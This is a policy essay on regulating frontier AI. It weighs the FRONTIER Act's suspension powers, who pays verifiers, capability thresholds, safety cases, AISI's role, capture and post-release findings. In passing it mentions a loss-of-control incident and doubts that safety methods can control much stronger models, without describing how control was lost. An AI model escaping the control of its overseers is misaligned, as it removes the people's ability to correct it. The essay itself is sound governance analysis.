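Under the bill, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that found such a risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. The bill defines catastrophic risk roughly as California's law does.

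In the hypothetical launch on 20 March, a verifier that made the finding on 10 March would have to refer it by 13 March. The secretary could issue a provisional order on 16 March, before the formal finding was complete. That order would lapse by 30 April unless the secretary replaced it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed on fresh evidence. The process is fast enough to act before the launch, but the standard of harm is hard to meet, because a model that helps novices break into one mock company network may not threaten 50 lives or $1 billion in damage.

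Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, or about $137 million a day, could afford the fine. But anyone who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would also bind others who knowingly helped the developer defy it, so a cloud company that kept running a suspended model after officials had notified it might break the law too.

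The bill would fix a gap in California's rules that the Hugging Face attack exposed. The bill counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, so if it had been law, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack within 72 hours of learning about it.

In exchange, the bill would override state rules on frontier developers' transparency, outside audits and incident reports. It delays the federal duty to publish a safety framework for a year after enactment but doesn't similarly delay the override. A supporter quoted by Capitol Releases wants state laws to remain until the federal replacements are ready. Developers would have even longer to hire an outside verifier, until about the middle of 2028 if the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and the department licensed a verifier as soon as its rules were due. States could still enforce laws that don't single out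 AI developers, such as those California is using against OpenAI.

### Who would test, and who would pay

Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would choose its own verifier and presumably pay for it. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier that was too lenient, but a verifier that was too strict might lose its client. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Few firms may be willing to do the work without that protection, but it also gives verifiers less reason to be careful.

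An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are paid strongly affects how honestly they report. Factories there normally picked and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. Congress could adapt this by charging developers a fee and letting the Commerce Department assign verifiers. But few people can test frontier models, so random assignment might often send the wrong expert.

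In October the Federation of American Scientists proposed a way to assess models without developers' money. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models under the existing executive order. These centres already have secure buildings and government contracts, and limits on their outside work keep them independent of developers. The NSA would no longer assess models against its own threshold, though government agencies would still make the final decision.

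This would probably produce better findings, but it would not give anyone new powers to act on them. The proposed assessors are also less independent of the government than of the industry. Anthropic, which has been fighting the Pentagon in court, might not see a centre that depends on Pentagon contracts as neutral. The proposal's published criteria would cover which "trusted partners" may use a model early, not which abilities make it too dangerous to release.

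Public money for testing is scarce. The American centre operates on roughly $10 million a year, according to LawAI (2026). A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns that in less than two hours. A levy could therefore multiply the centre's budget at little cost to the largest companies, but those companies might then expect more influence over how the centre spends the money.

Companies could also build up internal audit teams, which would give fewer outsiders access to secrets. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) acknowledges that in-house auditors raise greater concerns about independence. These teams could prepare evidence for an outside verifier but would be a poor replacement for one.

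### Deciding the limit before the test

An agreed capability threshold would settle some of the argument before anyone tests the model. The rule would specify a test, the result that counts as crossing the threshold, and what the developer must do if a model crosses it.

A rule could, for example, restrict a model to vetted users if it breaks into a network like Zero Energy in at least eight of 12 test runs. The developer could put it on general sale once expert testers had spent a fixed number of hours trying and failing to get the same help from the public version. The rule would have restricted GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded in all 12 runs, but not GPT-5.6 Sol, which always failed. With the threshold set in advance, officials would not have to decide under pressure in the last week before a launch, and they would find it harder to favour one company.

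Developers already accept the idea of capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies, and every policy in METR's original 2024 comparison used them. One American bill, described in Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), would require the Commerce Department to set official thresholds within 180 days. Developers of covered models would have to report certain dangerous behaviour and abilities within seven days. A duty to report is useful, but a much weaker consequence than a limit on release.

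Any numerical limit will be somewhat arbitrary. A model with a true success rate of 60% has about a 44% chance of succeeding in at least eight of 12 runs, so luck would largely decide whether the rule applied to it. More runs would reduce the role of luck but take more time and computing power. Luck would matter less for much stronger or weaker models. A model with a 90% success rate would almost always reach eight successes, while one with a 30% rate would do so about 1% of the time.

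A limit written into a statute could also become outdated within months, as Zero Energy did. The law would work better if it stated the general danger and let a regulator update the tests, with an expiry date that forces a review. The regulator would also need to consider whether an open-weight model already offers the same ability.

### What a safety case can add

Thresholds work best for measurable dangers. For others, a regulator could require a safety case, which is the developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough.

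In a safety case for GPT-6.2 Astra, the developer might argue that releasing the model publicly will not give ordinary criminals serious help with breaking into companies. It could try to show that the model lacks the ability, that the model's safeguards block such requests, or that its own monitors catch abusers quickly. AISI's results rule out the first argument, so the developer would have to rely on safeguards and monitoring. The developer would pay for writing the case, and the regulator could charge for reviewing it, as American nuclear regulators do.

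British law already uses safety cases in other industries. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the government required operators of offshore installations to write them. These safety cases have legal force because an operator may not run a platform until the regulator has accepted its case.

A safety case can also create false confidence. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft. In his official review (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the danger that destroyed the plane. An outside company, QinetiQ, had endorsed the work without reading BAE's reports. The people involved had assumed that an aircraft with a long service record must be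 safe, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

Frontier models would be harder to approve. AISI warned Burnham that there is still no reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems. If that remains true, an honest regulator might have to reject every safety case that depends on controlling a much stronger model. Some people would see this as a good reason to stop building such models, while others would call it a ban that Parliament never debated. Legislators should say whether they intend to block these models before they make safety cases compulsory.

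### Should the tester also be the enforcer?

AISI could become the regulator. It already has the staff and the tests, and developers would take its advice more seriously if it could block a release. Combining the roles would also save time, because the people who made a finding on 10 March would not have to explain it to another agency before 20 March.

AISI has not asked for this role, and said in October that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. With the power to impose sanctions, AISI could demand more documents, but developers' engineers might talk to its staff less freely.

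The accident in AISI's own tests in July is another reason to separate the roles. If AISI had been the regulator, it would have had to investigate itself. Congress avoided this conflict in transport by making the NTSB independent.

Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that AISI's job is to understand dangerous abilities and advise on them, so a separate regulator must be able to compel companies. That regulator would have trouble hiring experts. Without them, it would either accept whatever AISI told it or lose arguments with developers. It would need at least a small technical team, and AISI might lose some of its best people to it.

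Even with two separate agencies, developers would be guarded with AISI if it passed everything it heard to the regulator. American aviation has partly addressed this problem since 1976 by letting pilots report mistakes confidentially to the space agency NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally can't use these reports to punish pilots, except in cases of accidents or crimes. Removing names would achieve little in AI, because so few companies build frontier models. A law could instead protect a developer from fines for a weakness that it promptly reported and fixed, while requiring AISI to tell the regulator about any serious danger that remained.

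It seems better for Britain to give AISI a legal right to test models and to have a small regulator that must respond to AISI's serious findings within days and can order a delay. The developer might still become more guarded, but it could no longer withhold the model.

In the United States, the draft Great American AI Act would give the testing centre a permanent basis in law, with a director appointed by the commerce secretary (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The centre would be harder to abolish but would remain under the secretary, who ordered the restrictions on Fable 5.

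### Capture and political misuse

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. The AI industry is already helping to design its own rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation in June, the same week its chief executive met congressional leaders. Developers have knowledge that legislators need, but they also have an interest in rules that suit their existing methods.

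Experts also move between government and industry. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, objected to Matt Clifford's plan to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency, while taking a global lobbying job at Anthropic. Her letter, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), called this "a clear conflict of interest". A ban on holding both kinds of job at once is easy to justify, but a long ban on moving from one to the other would discourage the few people who understand frontier models from working for a regulator.

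A government could also use a safety power against a company it dislikes. The FRONTIER Act would require the secretary to give written reasons for an order, tell Congress within three days and prove the case at a hearing if the developer asks for one. It would also stop officials from using other laws to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This might rule out another letter like the one about Fable 5, unless officials gave a different reason, such as foreign espionage.

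But the secretary would make the final decision and appoint the under secretary who gives advice. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. A secretary with a weak case could therefore keep a model off the market for up to 45 days, more than twice as long as Fable 5 was unavailable. Letting a judge review the order within a week would reduce this risk without removing the emergency power.

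### What the public could see

Secrecy, such as that around the White House's testing framework, makes capture and misuse harder to detect. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish redacted versions of their verifiers' reports within 30 days, and officials could challenge excessive redactions. The secretary would have to publish final orders, but not provisional ones.

Redaction is already causing conflict. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some of the redacted information might help an attacker. A regulator with access to the full text could check this, but the public would have to trust the regulator.

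### Developers that leave or stay away

A large developer can't easily escape American rules by moving its headquarters abroad. The FRONTIER Act would cover foreign companies that do business in the United States, and few developers would give up that market. Britain has less bargaining power because most leading models come from abroad. If its rules were much stricter than those elsewhere, a developer could launch there late or not at all. Researchers at Oxford have warned MPs that the country can't count on continued access to the most advanced systems (Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026)). Britain could reduce the cost of compliance by accepting tests from trusted foreign institutes, provided that AISI received the full results.

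Foreign open-weight models are harder to deal with, because a government can fine companies that sell them within its borders but can't reach private copies. Nolan reports that the American framework appears to leave out open-weight models altogether. Strict rules for closed models alone could push some users towards open ones with weaker safeguards.

### Results that arrive after release

More than two months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI reported that the model could defeat Zero Energy. A rule that applied only before launch would not have covered that finding. Regulators therefore need the power to change the conditions of sale when new evidence appears. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would have seven days to report that its earlier favourable judgement no longer held.

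Testing could also start earlier. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The senators introduced it in September 2025, and Congress has not passed it. Testing before release might still be too late for a model that had already spent weeks working inside the company with internet access.

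Late results matter most for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. The FRONTIER Act would treat the publication of a model's weights as a major change that requires a new public report. But the developer could publish the report and the weights on the same day. For these releases, a binding test would need a waiting period between the report and the release of the weights.
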